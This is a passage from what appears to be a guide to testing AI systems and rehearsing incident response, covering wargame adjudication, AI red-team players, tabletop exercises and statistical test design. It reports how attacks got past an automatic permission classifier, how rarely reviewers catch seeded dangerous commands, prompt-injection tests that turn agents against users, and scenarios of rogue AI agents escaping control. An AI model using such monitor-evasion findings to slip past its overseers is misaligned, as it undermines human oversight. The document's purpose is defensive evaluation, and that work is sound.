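Adjudicators strongly influence what a wargame appears to show. *Thumb on the scale* (Epstein, 2026) cites the wargaming scholar Stephen Downes-Martin, who calls the adjudicator the dominant player because everyone else has to accept the adjudicator's version of events.

Military handbooks distinguish several methods of adjudication. In rigid adjudication, fixed rules and data determine the result. In free adjudication, experts use their judgment. Semi-rigid adjudication starts from the rules but lets the lead adjudicator change the outcome. A panel can also decide. Each member independently estimates the chance of success, and the panel uses the median estimate. Prussian officers began with tables and dice in the 1820s, but by the 1870s many umpires had turned to judgment because the rules were too slow.

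Epstein tested how much the method of adjudication matters, using AI models as judges. In nine computer-run games with scripted players, each player stated an action's chance of success, and an adjudicator turned this into a target number. The roll of a 20-sided die then decided whether the action succeeded. One player claimed a 60% chance and rolled a 10. Under the rulebook, the target was 9 and the roll gained 2, so the action succeeded. An AI judge that was free to set the target chose 12 and added nothing to the roll, so the same action failed.

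Epstein then had two AI judges rule again on the same 378 actions with the same dice rolls. They changed 3% to 6% of the outcomes when they started from the rulebook's number, and 14% to 16% when they set the number themselves. Such changes barely affected the total number of successes. When a panel of four AI judges disagreed with the rulebook on 40 outcomes, the total rose only from 271 to 279. A wargame's score, such as 10 attacks out of 21, may therefore be more reliable than the list of which attacks succeeded, even though an organisation uses the list to decide what to fix.

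Wide disagreement within the panel did not mark the least reliable rulings, although Epstein had expected it to. The number of rulings behind a conclusion is a better guide to its reliability. One conclusion that rested on 190 rulings came out the same in all nine games, whichever adjudicator made the first set of rulings. Another that rested on 15 held in six to nine of the nine games, depending on the adjudicator. Since there were no correct answers, the study measured consistency rather than accuracy. Epstein's preprint has not been peer reviewed, and human experts may behave differently from AI judges.

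Military wargamers disagree about how far computer models should replace experts. In *Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames*, Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar (2025) of the US Naval War College defend expert judgment. They argue that an expert's reasoning can be challenged, while people tend to accept a model's answer without question, even if it depends on guesses about future wars. They still think models can help prepare for a game. Experts at the college agree in advance on tables of likely results for adjudicators to consult, and models can contribute to those tables. Ruling with these tables is close to the semi-rigid method, which was the more consistent of the two in Epstein's test.

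Their objection to models has less force when the subject is an AI system, because a company can often run its own agent in a test environment, whereas nobody can start a war to see whether a move would work. When such a test is possible, the adjudicator should have it run instead of guessing, at least for paths that could do serious harm.

Blue will often claim that the reviewer would stop a path. The adjudicator should credit this defence only to the extent that the reviewers have caught seeded errors in tests. At the 13.6% detection rate in Anthropic's study, a path that relies on a reviewer missing one dangerous command would succeed about 86% of the time. If the organisation has never tested its reviewers, the defence is what Janssen grades as "asserted", meaning stated without enough evidence, and it should not count towards a decision.

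### AI players

AI models can play the adversary at any hour and produce far more paths than a group of people could in an afternoon, but their weaknesses are less obvious. In November 2025 the National Security Institute at George Mason University had ChatGPT play Russia in a crisis game against 15 NATO defence attachés and other senior military representatives. *Playing the Adversary* (Wolfe, 2026) reports that ChatGPT kept up coherent pressure for five turns and posed dilemmas that divided the players. When Norway tried to inspect a Russian drilling platform, ChatGPT responded with armed coast guard ships, a protest at the UN and staged media footage.

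But experts on Russia found the AI too logical and measured. It never made a direct nuclear threat or took a disproportionate risk, and it often didn't explain its choices. Wolfe attributes the caution partly to the instructions, which penalised escalation, so a stronger model might have behaved similarly. A red team this logical could overlook a customer who acts out of spite or an employee who clicks the wrong button.

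Instructions can also push an AI player toward escalation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, ran a border crisis between two nuclear-armed states with AI players. The players avoided war until the researchers gave one side an explicit goal of settling the dispute on its own terms. The players then used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and caution that they cannot say what caused the difference. Anyone who uses an AI red team should still vary its instructions, because the paths it finds may reflect the wording of its goal more than the system's weaknesses.

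Running one model many times does not reveal its biases. League and Dawson compare this to repeatedly weighing a steak with the butcher's thumb on the scale. In a set of their Napoleonic games, an AI-run France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, regardless of earlier events. Using the same model as both the red team and the system under test could be even worse, because it may miss the mistakes it would make itself. It is safer to have people add their own paths first and then use models from several developers.

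### Estimating what the teams missed

Two red teams that work independently can give a rough idea of how many paths neither has found. The calculation comes from biology. According to El Emam and Laitenberger, researchers developed it to estimate the size of animal populations, and software engineers adopted it to decide whether a document needed another inspection for defects. The simplest version is:

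estimated total = paths found by team A × paths found by team B ÷ paths found by both

Suppose team A finds 20 paths, team B finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. Team A has found 10 of team B's 15 paths, or two-thirds. If its 20 paths are also two-thirds of all paths, the total is 30. Together, the teams have found 20 + 15 − 10 = 25 different paths, so about 5 remain to be found.

With numbers this small, the estimate changes a lot with the overlap. If the teams shared 7 paths, the estimated total would be about 43, and if they shared 13, it would be about 23. Someone also has to decide when two paths are the same, which affects the estimate. For example, disguising intruders as soldiers and hiding them with patches could count as two paths or as two versions of one.

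A more serious problem is that the formula assumes that a path found by one team is no more or less likely to be found by the other. In practice, some paths are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 40 paths, 20 obvious and 20 subtle, and each team has a 90% chance of finding each obvious path and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each team finds 20 paths, of which about 16.4 are on both lists. The formula then gives a total of about 24. Since the teams have found between 23 and 24 different paths, they would conclude that they had missed at most one, when they had missed about 16.

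Shared training, similar jobs and the same briefing all produce blind spots like these. Two copies of one AI model would have even more in common. The estimate can also be too high if the organisers have one team look for attacks and the other for accidents, because the teams' lists then hardly overlap.

*Quantitative evaluation of capture-recapture models to control software inspections* supports this caution. It tested several versions of the method on data from real inspections and found that, with fewer than four inspectors, none was accurate enough and the estimates were substantially too low. A company that can afford only one red team can at least have four or more members write down their paths separately before they talk, then compare the lists. The resulting estimate is most useful as a warning to keep looking when it is high, because a low estimate is weak evidence that the team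 has found most of the paths.

In the SEI exercise, the blue team had anticipated 10 of the red team's 21 attacks. If those 21 were typical of all possible attacks, blue's analysis covered about half of all possible attacks. But the teams used versions of the same method and named the same losses, so they probably missed some of the same attacks, and the true share may be lower.

### What a wargame cannot establish

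A wargame shows what could go wrong but gives almost no information about how often it will. In the SEI exercise, 3 of 21 attacks succeeded, but that rate doesn't give a real attack's chance of success, because the red team chose attacks it thought would work, and a real enemy could use the decoy every night. Similarly, an agent that pays a refund twice when the payment system is slow might do so ten times a day or once in ten years. The company can find out which only from logs, records of past incidents or tests. Until it has such data, it can rank the paths by how much harm they would do and whether anyone could undo it.

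The findings also depend on the players and the adjudicators. A timid red team, or an adjudicator who accepts every defence, can make a dangerous system look safe. When a game finds few weaknesses, readers need the names of the players, the paths they tried and the reasons for each ruling to tell whether the system has few weaknesses or the game missed them.

Even experienced wargamers fail to foresee some outcomes. The Naval War College has run wargames since 1887, and between the world wars its students played out a war with Japan many times. Compton and colleagues quote Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in World War II, as telling an audience at the college that the players had foreseen everything in the war except the kamikaze attacks. He was a guest of the college at the time, so he may have overstated how much they foresaw.

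## Rehearsing the response with the people who would act

Even after a good wargame, an organisation will sometimes face a failure it did not foresee or could not prevent. The damage then depends on how quickly people respond. In a tabletop exercise, officials or staff rehearse their response by talking through a simulated crisis as it unfolds. The exercise starts after something has gone wrong, whereas teams in a wargame argue about whether it could. The tabletop exercise tests whether people would notice the failure, agree on what it is, and have the authority and means to act in time.

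A response can break down at any of these points, as it did at Knight Capital, where staff noticed the problem but could not quickly find its source.

### How to run an exercise

The organisers first choose one decision to test, such as whether to stop a system from rejecting insurance claims. A vague subject like "an AI failure" leads to a general discussion, and afterwards nobody can say whether the group did well. Before the exercise, the organisers should write down what a good decision would be and when the evidence first supports it.

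They then write the injects, which are timed pieces of new information. Staff usually learn of an AI failure from a complaint, an odd figure in a report or a call from a journalist, rather than from a message saying the AI has failed. The injects should look like these, and a few should be irrelevant. Each should go only to the person who would normally receive it, because part of the test is whether that person tells anyone else.

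The scenario does not need an attacker. Of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021, 95% were unintentional, according to an analysis cited in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a set of slides for In-Q-Tel, which invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The analysis predates current AI agents and may undercount attacks, since victims may keep them secret, but an organisation that rehearses only attacks is probably neglecting its most common failures.

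Participants should play their own roles, and the group should include deputies and someone from the night shift. If only one manager may stop the system, the scenario can put her on a long flight. When a participant says "I would call the vendor", the facilitator should ask for the number and have someone dial it.

A notetaker records who makes each decision, on what evidence, and when, in both scenario time and real time. Real time matters because a half-hour argument about who is in charge would take just as long in a crisis. Afterwards, each problem goes to a named person with a deadline to fix it, and the organisers test the fix.

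### An exercise at an insurer

Suppose an insurer's AI system decides 100 claims an hour, day and night, and normally rejects 10 of them. In the exercise, a software update makes it reject 6 valid claims an hour as well. The organisers set the times of the scripted events up to Tuesday morning. The participants supply the rest of the timeline by explaining what they would do, whom they would ask and how long each step would take.

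| Time in the scenario | New information | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 08:00 | None; the faulty update takes effect | None |
| Monday 14:00 | Three customers say they sent documents that the system calls missing | A call-centre manager logs three separate complaints |
| Tuesday 09:00 | The system rejected 14% of Monday's claims, up from 10% | An analyst starts reading rejected claims |
| Tuesday 11:00 | Of 20 rejected claims, 8 were valid | The claims manager blames the system and asks for a halt to automatic rejections |
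| Wednesday 10:00 | None | The operations director approves the halt |
| Wednesday 10:30 | None | An engineer switches off automatic rejections |

The system rejects 303 valid claims over 50.5 hours. Staff take 25 hours to notice the problem, 2 to understand it, 23 to get permission to act and half an hour to act. During those 23 hours, everyone involved knows the system is wrong. The claims manager thinks the IT department must decide. The IT director wants the operations director's approval, because a halt creates work for claims staff, and the operations director wants to hear from the lawyers the next morning.

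The company could let the claims manager on duty suspend automatic rejections without asking anyone. If that cut the wait for permission to half an hour, wrong rejections would fall to 168. The company could also count rejections over six hours instead of waiting for a daily report. By Monday afternoon there would be about 96 in six hours instead of the usual 60, enough to trigger an alert. With both changes, the company would stop the automatic rejections after about 9 hours, when about 54 claims had been wrongly rejected.

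The exercise should continue after the halt. Staff then have to decide the 16 claims an hour that the system would have rejected. At 10 minutes each, this takes 4 people on duty at all times if each is to be busy no more than 80% of the time. Someone also has to recheck about 800 rejections from the previous two days, which is another 135 hours of work. A company without these people may hesitate to stop the system even if its policy allows it.

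Participants tend to underestimate how long things take, because everyone they need is in the room. The company can test the most important estimates, for example by phoning the operations director one night without warning, or by having the engineer switch off rejections on a test copy of the system.

### The "Day After" method

RAND, an American research organisation, has used a form of tabletop exercise called "The Day After" for more than three decades. *"The Day After..." Study* (Millot, Molander and Wilson, 1993) describes an early series for the US Air Force on the spread of nuclear weapons. More than 200 people took part, mostly from government, the military and research organisations in Washington. Groups of 6 to 12 acted as advisers to the president and wrote the president a memo at each step.

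Participants began on "the day of" a critical change, such as a hostile country acquiring nuclear weapons. They moved on to "the day after" someone had used such weapons. Then they went back to "the day before", months or years earlier, and considered what policies could make the crisis less likely or less harmful. By then they had tried to manage the crisis with whatever was available, so they had a better idea of what was missing.

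Millot and colleagues considered a two-sided game, with one group playing the new nuclear power, but rejected it. Each game might have gone differently, which would have made the groups' decisions hard to compare, and running the games would have distracted the researchers from observing. They also rejected a questionnaire, partly because percentages would suggest more precision than they could justify. They had chosen participants for their range of views and did not claim that the findings had "statistical relevance". They designed the method to discover which issues and options people would raise. A company that wants to know how fast its staff would respond also has to time the exercise and record their decisions.

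RAND now uses a shorter version for AI crises. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario in which a cyberattack takes over vehicles, robots and infrastructure and kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Each run lasted two hours and required no preparation. A facilitator played the national security adviser, and the participants played the president's other senior advisers. In the first turn, the participants didn't know who was responsible. In the second, set a week later, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were still spreading.

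The participants' preferred responses depended on whom they blamed, and some were incompatible. They wanted to prepare for a confrontation in places such as the Taiwan Strait if China was responsible, but they wanted China's rapid help in locking down networks if the cause was a rogue AI agent. So they also looked for actions that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Similarly, the insurer's halt protects customers whether the cause is the update, bad data or an intruder.

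Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, so most were not people who would handle such a crisis. One run had only one current or former official among its 12 players. Smith and colleagues wanted a broad mix because the problem is so uncertain, and they plan to compare many more runs before judging which policies are best. Their results can help find gaps in preparation, but provide little evidence of how quickly the actual office-holders would agree.

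### Exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France

RAND Europe, the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec, used the method with three European governments. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one exercise in each country, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played Cabinet members over two turns.

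In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional advanced AI model, for large-scale cyberattacks. The government had publicly backed and funded its developer. In the first turn, ministers could put pressure on the developer. In the second, a competitor released an equally capable model with few safeguards. The new model was open-weight, so anyone could download and run it, and the government lost its influence. Other organisers can also have the second turn remove whatever the group relied on in the first. At the insurer, for example, the engineer might find that the off switch belongs to an outside supplier whose office is closed.

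Officials in all three countries had trouble deciding when a series of attacks becomes a national crisis. Without agreed thresholds, they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They could not assess the model's risks independently and had to rely on the developer, which had reasons to play down those risks. They also had no baseline assessment of how exposed critical infrastructure was, so they could not tell what to protect first. International negotiations moved too slowly to help during the crisis.

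Acting against FlowGPT's developer would also have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company. A manager who championed an AI system faces a smaller version of this problem when asked to switch it off, which is a reason to also give someone else the authority to stop it.

The officials wanted agreed thresholds, their own technical experts, regular reviews of cyber defences and arrangements for getting information from developers. They also wanted international agreements that could take effect quickly. They found specific advice to the most exposed organisations more useful than a broad warning or silence.

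The 45 to 60 people who reached these conclusions all worked through the same scenario, so their agreement across three countries is weaker evidence than it seems. A scenario built around a state-backed developer was likely to make officials worry about depending on such a developer, and a different scenario might have produced different priorities. The wish for thresholds is easier to generalise, because officials in almost any crisis have to decide when the situation counts as a crisis.

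### What the plan should settle beforehand

An exercise goes better if there is a plan to test. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) examines emergencies in which people can no longer adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI system. It found that there were no clear thresholds for triggering an emergency response to such an incident and that AI developers had no common approach to escalation.

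Somani and colleagues make recommendations for detection, escalation and containment. Governments and developers should agree on what counts as loss of control and on the signs that reveal it. Developers should define how staff raise the alarm, and practise doing so regularly. Governments should consider making incident reporting compulsory, and should protect employees who disclose incidents. Developers should also prepare fast and flexible containment measures, but the paper warns that these may not work if the AI has gained control of significant resources before anyone detects the problem.

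For less extreme failures, Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before deployment. Finding the cause of a failure can take weeks, and the plan covers what to do with the system in the meantime. At the insurer, staff need two hours to see that the system is rejecting valid claims, but they may need much longer to find out why. Under the containment plan, they would send the system's rejections to human reviewers until they know the cause.

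Brennen also says that an organisation's wider policy on AI incidents should settle who decides during an incident, who takes part in the response and who is accountable for it. The policy should set out how to judge an incident's urgency, reproduce the fault, preserve affected systems and data as evidence, and communicate with others. It should also set out when to keep watching a misbehaving system and when to stop it, and someone has to keep the policy up to date.

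No plan can cover every failure. In April 2025 the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, simulated a possible loss of control at an AI company, with participants playing US agencies and foreign governments. Its report, *Responding to the Unknown* (2025), quotes one participant, Peter Huang, as saying that there was "no plan, no manual" for such events and that writing a comprehensive one seemed impossible. But even without predicting the faulty update, the insurer can decide who may halt rejections, which figures should prompt that person to act and who will take over the work. A short plan that settles these points can be used even for faults that nobody has imagined.

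### CISA's exercises and playbook

CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents in June 2024. More than 50 AI experts spent four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia, working through an attack on a system that used AI. Participants included the FBI, the National Security Agency, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon Web Services. The exercise focused mainly on how they would share information and work together.

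CyberScoop's *CISA leads first tabletop exercise for AI cybersecurity* reports that participants discussed what counts as an AI-related incident. Clayton Romans, a CISA official, said that companies new to the field needed to develop a common vocabulary with those that had worked with the agency for years. Without one, a company might not recognise an incident as the kind CISA wanted to hear about, and so not report it.

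CISA used the exercise to help write a playbook, then tested a draft in a second exercise. According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, participants in the second exercise included critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI. About 150 specialists took part in the two exercises. The published playbook explains how companies can voluntarily share information about AI incidents and what CISA may do with it.

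Testing the draft playbook on the people who would have to use it is good practice for any organisation, and can reveal an instruction that nobody understands or a contact who has left. But the playbook relies on voluntary sharing, so companies may still keep quiet in a real incident when reporting could harm their reputation. An exercise in which everyone has come to cooperate is a poor test of whether companies would report a real incident.

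### Whether rehearsal improves the response

These exercises provide only weak evidence that rehearsal improves responses. Smith and colleagues recorded what participants said they needed, and Shamir and colleagues drew up a list of priorities. CISA's exercises had a more concrete result because they led to changes in a playbook, but the agency's announcement of the playbook includes no measure of whether companies now report incidents sooner or contain them faster.

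A change in participants' opinions is not enough either. Molander, Riddile and Wilson ran a Day After exercise on cyberattacks six times in the first half of 1995, revising it as they went. In *Strategic Information Warfare* (1996), they observed that the more time people spent on the subject, the more hard problems they saw. The participants may have learned something about the threat, but a scenario written to be alarming could have the same effect even if the threat were small.

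Gaps found in an exercise may also go unrepaired. The first recommendation from the 1995 exercises was to decide who in the US government should be in charge. Participants worried that the country might not know who was attacking it, and some doubted that it could shut down infrastructure during a crisis. Thirty years later, Smith and colleagues' participants again wanted faster ways to identify an attacker and doubted the government's ability to shut down vulnerable systems. The similarity is only suggestive, because the technology had changed enormously and RAND wrote both scenarios around an uncertain attacker. Still, if an exercise report doesn't name a person responsible for each repair, another exercise a few years later could easily find the same gaps.

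The benefit of rehearsing is hard to measure from real incidents, because serious ones are rare and organisations that rehearse may also have better staff and equipment. A company with many similar teams could measure it better by choosing half of them at random to rehearse. Some weeks later, it would give all the teams an unannounced drill and compare how long each took to notice the fault, identify it and stop the system. The drill should use a new scenario, because the teams that rehearsed may otherwise remember the answer.

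Most companies have too few teams for such a trial, but they can check individual repairs directly. If the insurer gives its claims managers the power to suspend rejections, it can ask the manager on duty at three in the morning to suspend them on a test system. If that takes half an hour instead of 23 hours, the insurer knows the repair works, even if it never learns whether the discussion made anyone better at handling a crisis.

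## Testing with inputs the system has not met

A tabletop exercise tests the people around an AI system, but the system itself also needs testing, partly with novel inputs, which are cases unlike those in its training data or earlier tests. An input can be novel to a system even when people consider it routine. In February 2007, six American F-22 fighters were flying across the Pacific when their computers crashed at the international date line, which airliners cross every day. The crash took down the navigation, the fuel systems and part of the communications. Wood (2023) writes in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* that some of the code apparently could not handle the sudden change of date.

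### Four kinds of novel input

The company whose agents pay refunds would meet four kinds of novel input. The most common is an unseen but ordinary case, such as a familiar complaint from a new customer. Conditions can also shift, as when the company starts selling in Brazil and thousands of requests differ from the old ones in the same way. Other requests combine familiar features that seldom occur together, such as a gift card, a partial return and a change of currency. Finally, an adversary can choose an input because the system handles it badly.

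A test supports conclusions only about the kinds of input it represents, so good results on one kind provide little evidence about another. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) describes an extreme case in which a system fails on every input of a type that is almost absent from the test but makes up almost all of real use. The test would find nothing wrong, so a clean result puts no upper limit on failures in real use unless there is reason to think the test resembles that use.

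Kaur also compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries. The prompts in these sets were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. The comparison did not include real attacks, so the prompts may still resemble them.

An adversary differs from the other three kinds because chance no longer limits the damage. The company will hardly notice if the refund agent mishandles one e-mail in a million, but a thief who finds that e-mail can send it every day.

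### Held-out cases

The usual way to test an agent on ordinary cases it has not seen is to collect past requests, with the correct decision for each, and set some aside before anyone starts writing the agent's instructions. All requests from one customer should stay in the same group, because otherwise the test partly repeats cases that the developers have already worked on. If the company sets aside the most recent months, it also gets a mild test of how the agent handles changing conditions.

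The developers run the finished agent on these cases and count its errors. If they use the errors to improve the agent, they need new held-out cases to test the next version.

Anthropic followed this procedure with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to improve the classifier that can replace Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic reports that Apollo shared some attacks that had got past the classifier, Anthropic strengthened it, and Apollo tested it again on attacks Anthropic had never seen. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. A fix can therefore break something that used to work, and only repeating the old tests will reveal this. Overall, the classifier missed 7% of the attacks, down from 12%. The 7% figure makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, because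 it includes the attacks Anthropic had used to improve it.

### Changes with a predictable effect

Held-out cases take a lot of work to prepare, because someone has to decide the correct answer to each one. Metamorphic testing, which three computer scientists proposed in 1998, avoids most of this work. Testers may not know the right answer to a request, but they often know how a change in the request should affect the answer.

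The tester takes any real request and records the agent's decision. Software then changes the request in a way that should affect the decision predictably, and runs the agent again. If the two decisions are not related as expected, at least one is probably wrong.

| Change to the refund request | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Rephrase it | Same decision |
| Replace the customer's name | Same decision |
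| Add an irrelevant sentence about the weather | Same decision |
| Double the price the customer paid | The refund doubles |
| Move the purchase to before the return period | The agent refuses |

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, give a real example. GPT-4 was asked whether one statement followed from another. It correctly answered that there was no clear relation, but after a paraphrase it answered that the statement did follow. The software could flag the contradiction without being given the correct answer.

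Cho and his co-authors ran about 560,000 such tests on GPT-4 and two other models, using 36 kinds of change. On average, 18% of the tests found a violation, and for one kind of change the figure reached 80%. When the researchers checked 937 violations by hand, only about 62% were real errors. Current models may do much better than these older ones, but the false alarms are more likely to persist because they come mainly from language itself. A paraphrase can alter the meaning by accident, and two different answers can both be acceptable.

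At those rates, 1,000 tests would flag 180 apparent violations, of which about 112 would be real. A person would need 9 hours to sort the real ones from the false alarms, at 3 minutes per flag. Tests of a refund agent should produce fewer false alarms, because software can compare two amounts more reliably than two paragraphs.

The method also misses consistent errors. An agent that refuses every valid claim from Brazil will refuse the rephrased claims too, so a company still needs some cases with known answers. But a change to the input is quick to define and can be applied to any number of requests. In *From Untestable to Testable*, Terragni (2026) advises companies to start with five to ten changes suited to their own system and to rerun the tests whenever the model or its instructions change. In these reruns, a rise in the share of violations matters more than the share itself.

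Researchers are extending the method from single answers to agents. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models*, a 2026 survey, includes testing agents among the method's applications. Terragni suggests, for example, that under well-defined conditions a group of agents should reach the same final answer whatever order they run in.

### Covering combinations

Rare combinations are hard to test because there are so many of them. If a refund request has 10 features, such as country, payment method and product type, and each has 4 possible values, there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 different requests. Testing them one after another, at a minute each, would take about two years.

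Pairwise testing covers every pair of values instead. Ten features form 45 pairs, and each pair has 4 × 4 = 16 combinations of values, for a total of 720 value pairs. A single request contains 45 of them, so software can fit all 720 into a few dozen requests. One request would come from Brazil and use a gift card, and another would come from Brazil and use a bank transfer.

The justification comes from ordinary software. According to *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a page from the US standards agency NIST, studies between 1999 and 2004 found that one or two factors caused most failures. Progressively fewer failures required three or more factors, and almost none required more than six.

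Pair coverage can miss failures that need three or more factors. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* describes a fault in a medical device that appeared only if the device had given a dose on demand, 31 days had passed, the pump time was unchanged and the battery was charged. The 10 features of a refund request have 53,760 four-way combinations of values. A set of 30 requests can contain at most 6,300 of them, or 12%. NIST therefore recommends covering four-way to six-way combinations when failures would be serious. In this example, four-way coverage takes at least 256 requests, and considerably more in practice.

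*TestifAI* (2026), a paper on testing AI models, points out that the approach assumes most failures involve few factors. It is less clear that this holds for AI, and Wan and Wang (2026) give a reason for doubt in *M³-Test*. They asked four AI models 1,500 questions about pictures, then distorted the picture, the wording of the question, or both. With 20 ways to distort each, there were 400 combinations. In one case, a model still answered correctly when the picture was slightly blurred or when a few characters in the question were garbled, but the two together changed its answer from "black" to "brown".

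For each of the two newest models, Wan and Wang selected the questions that the model had answered correctly under all 40 single distortions. The models failed between 26% and 29% of these questions under at least one combination of distortions. This barely showed in the average, because the models failed fewer than 0.6% of the individual tests of combinations. When Wan and Wang reran the failed tests, the models failed about 90% of them again, so chance explains little of the result.

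With only 25 combination tests per question, pairwise testing found 53% to 57% of the vulnerable questions. Starting with the strongest distortions found 65% to 68%. The best method started with the combinations that had most often made other models fail, and found about 80%. All four models were far smaller than the leading commercial ones, so these percentages may not apply to larger models. Still, a company can easily keep a list of the combinations that made its last model fail and try those first on the next.

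### Simulation

An agent's errors may appear only after several steps, or only when something else goes wrong at the same time. Testers can look for such errors in a simulation, where the agent deals with invented customers and a copy of the payment system. They can make the payment system slow to confirm, have a customer send the same request twice, or run a month of requests in an afternoon. At the end, they compare the money the agent paid with the money the company owed, rather than relying only on the agent's account of what it did.

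A simulation contains only what its builders put into it. If the simulated payment system always confirms within a second, testers will never see the agent pay twice because a confirmation was slow. The builders should take delays, errors and customer behaviour from real logs, and check that the simulation reproduces past failures.

Anyone who cites a simulation should be able to produce its records. In June 2023, news outlets around the world reported that an AI drone had "killed" its operator in a US Air Force simulation because the operator could veto its attacks. Wood recounts that the simulation never took place, and that the colonel who had described it later called it a thought experiment. Wood argues that even a real result of this kind would not have been a reason to abandon the project, because tests are meant to find such behaviour before anyone deploys the system.

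### Searching for failures

The methods so far use tests that someone chose in advance. In an adaptive search, each result determines the next test. A person or program might find that the agent correctly refuses a claim made one day after the return period ends. The tester would then vary the amount, the product and the customer's explanation, and keep the changes that bring the agent closer to paying. The paths that a wargame left undecided are good starting points for the search.

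An adaptive search is the closest of these methods to what an adversary does but, as in a wargame, the share of attempts that succeed does not measure how often the system fails in ordinary use. A search that finds no failures also does not count as hundreds of passed tests. Kaur argues that an expert who makes a hundred attempts, each based on the last, has run one trial. A second trial requires starting again with a different person who knows nothing of the first.

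A single search that finds nothing can still be strong evidence if it would probably have found a serious weakness. In Kaur's illustration, a search succeeds against 90% of unsafe systems and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the system is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If the search instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable systems, a failure lowers the odds by a factor of only 1.5, because the search succeeds against nearly every system, safe or not. A company can estimate the success rate against unsafe systems the same way it would measure its reviewers, by planting a known weakness in a copy of the system and seeing whether the searchers find it.

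### How many tests are enough

Suppose a system fails at a rate p, and each test is an independent random draw from the cases it will meet. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this is the 95% upper bound:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The same limit applies when reviewers find no errors in a random sample of an agent's actions. Kaur traces this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and calculates how many clean tests each rate requires. The last column shows what each rate would mean for a system making a million decisions a day.

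| To show a failure rate below | Tests needed, with no failures | Failures a day at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 100 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | 10 |

So even after about 30,000 tests without a failure, the company could face 100 failures a day. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much harm a failure does and on what the company counts as a failure. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) makes the same projection from test results to daily use under three definitions of failure. The comparison between models changes with the definition, so testers should choose the definition before they see any results.

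A single failure in 30,000 tests raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 in 10,000 to about 1.6 in 10,000. Fixing the fault creates a different system, so developers have to restart the count from zero unless they can show that the repair could not have affected the earlier results.

The bound also holds only if the testers notice every failure. If an automatic grader detects only 80% of failures, the company needs about 37,500 clean tests instead of 30,000.

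### No successes in 720 attempts

In 2026 Anthropic commissioned a company called Trajectory Labs to test whether attackers could turn AI agents against their users. Trajectory Labs wrote 72 scenarios, did not share them with Anthropic, and ran each one 10 times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models running with the automatic classifier.

If the attempts were independent, the upper bound would be 3/720, or about 0.4%. But ten runs of one scenario are not independent, since a system that resists a scenario once will probably resist it again. In the extreme case where the repeats add no information, the test amounts to 72 trials, and the upper bound for a new scenario is 3/72, or about 4%.

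The truth usually lies in between, and Kaur describes the standard correction:

effective number of tests = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

Here m is the number of runs per scenario and ρ (rho) measures how alike their results are, from 0 for independent runs to 1 for identical ones. If ρ is 0.1, the 720 attempts are equivalent to about 379 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.8%. If ρ is 0.5, they are equivalent to about 131, and the bound is about 2.3%. Kaur cautions that these figures are approximations. This result also can't be used to estimate ρ, because 720 identical outcomes don't show whether a success in one run would have come with successes in the others.

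The 4% applies only to new scenarios like these 72. Trajectory Labs had refined the attacks against an older Claude model, so the result doesn't cover an attacker who can practise on the current model. It also used its own connection between the agents and the web browser, and did not test the safeguards in the companies' browser products.

The test could expose a weakness, though, since the same 720 attempts succeeded 42 times against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with a comparable automatic reviewer and 137 times without it. The test shows much less about what Anthropic's classifier contributed, because the attacks succeeded against the Claude models in an average of only 0.09% of attempts even without any such check. At that rate, 720 attempts would produce less than one success on average, so a result of zero would be unremarkable.

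Published results of zero failures are often harder to interpret than this one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, a 2026 paper, examined such results from several AI developers and found that the developers had counted different things. One OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task. An Anthropic result was a count of tasks, each of which the model could attempt 30 times, and in a Google report the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30. A developer that reports "0%" without giving the number of tests may also have rounded down from a few failures. To interpret such a figure, a reader needs the number of separate scenarios, the number of runs of each and the exact number of failures.

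### Failures nobody imagined

A common objection to testing is that testers can only try what they can imagine. This is largely true of hand-written scenarios and simulations, but a random sample of real requests can contain problems that no tester thought of. Such a sample can also give some idea of what remains undiscovered. A classic estimate, developed by Good and Turing, is:

chance that the next case shows a new kind of failure ≈ kinds of failure seen exactly once ÷ cases tested

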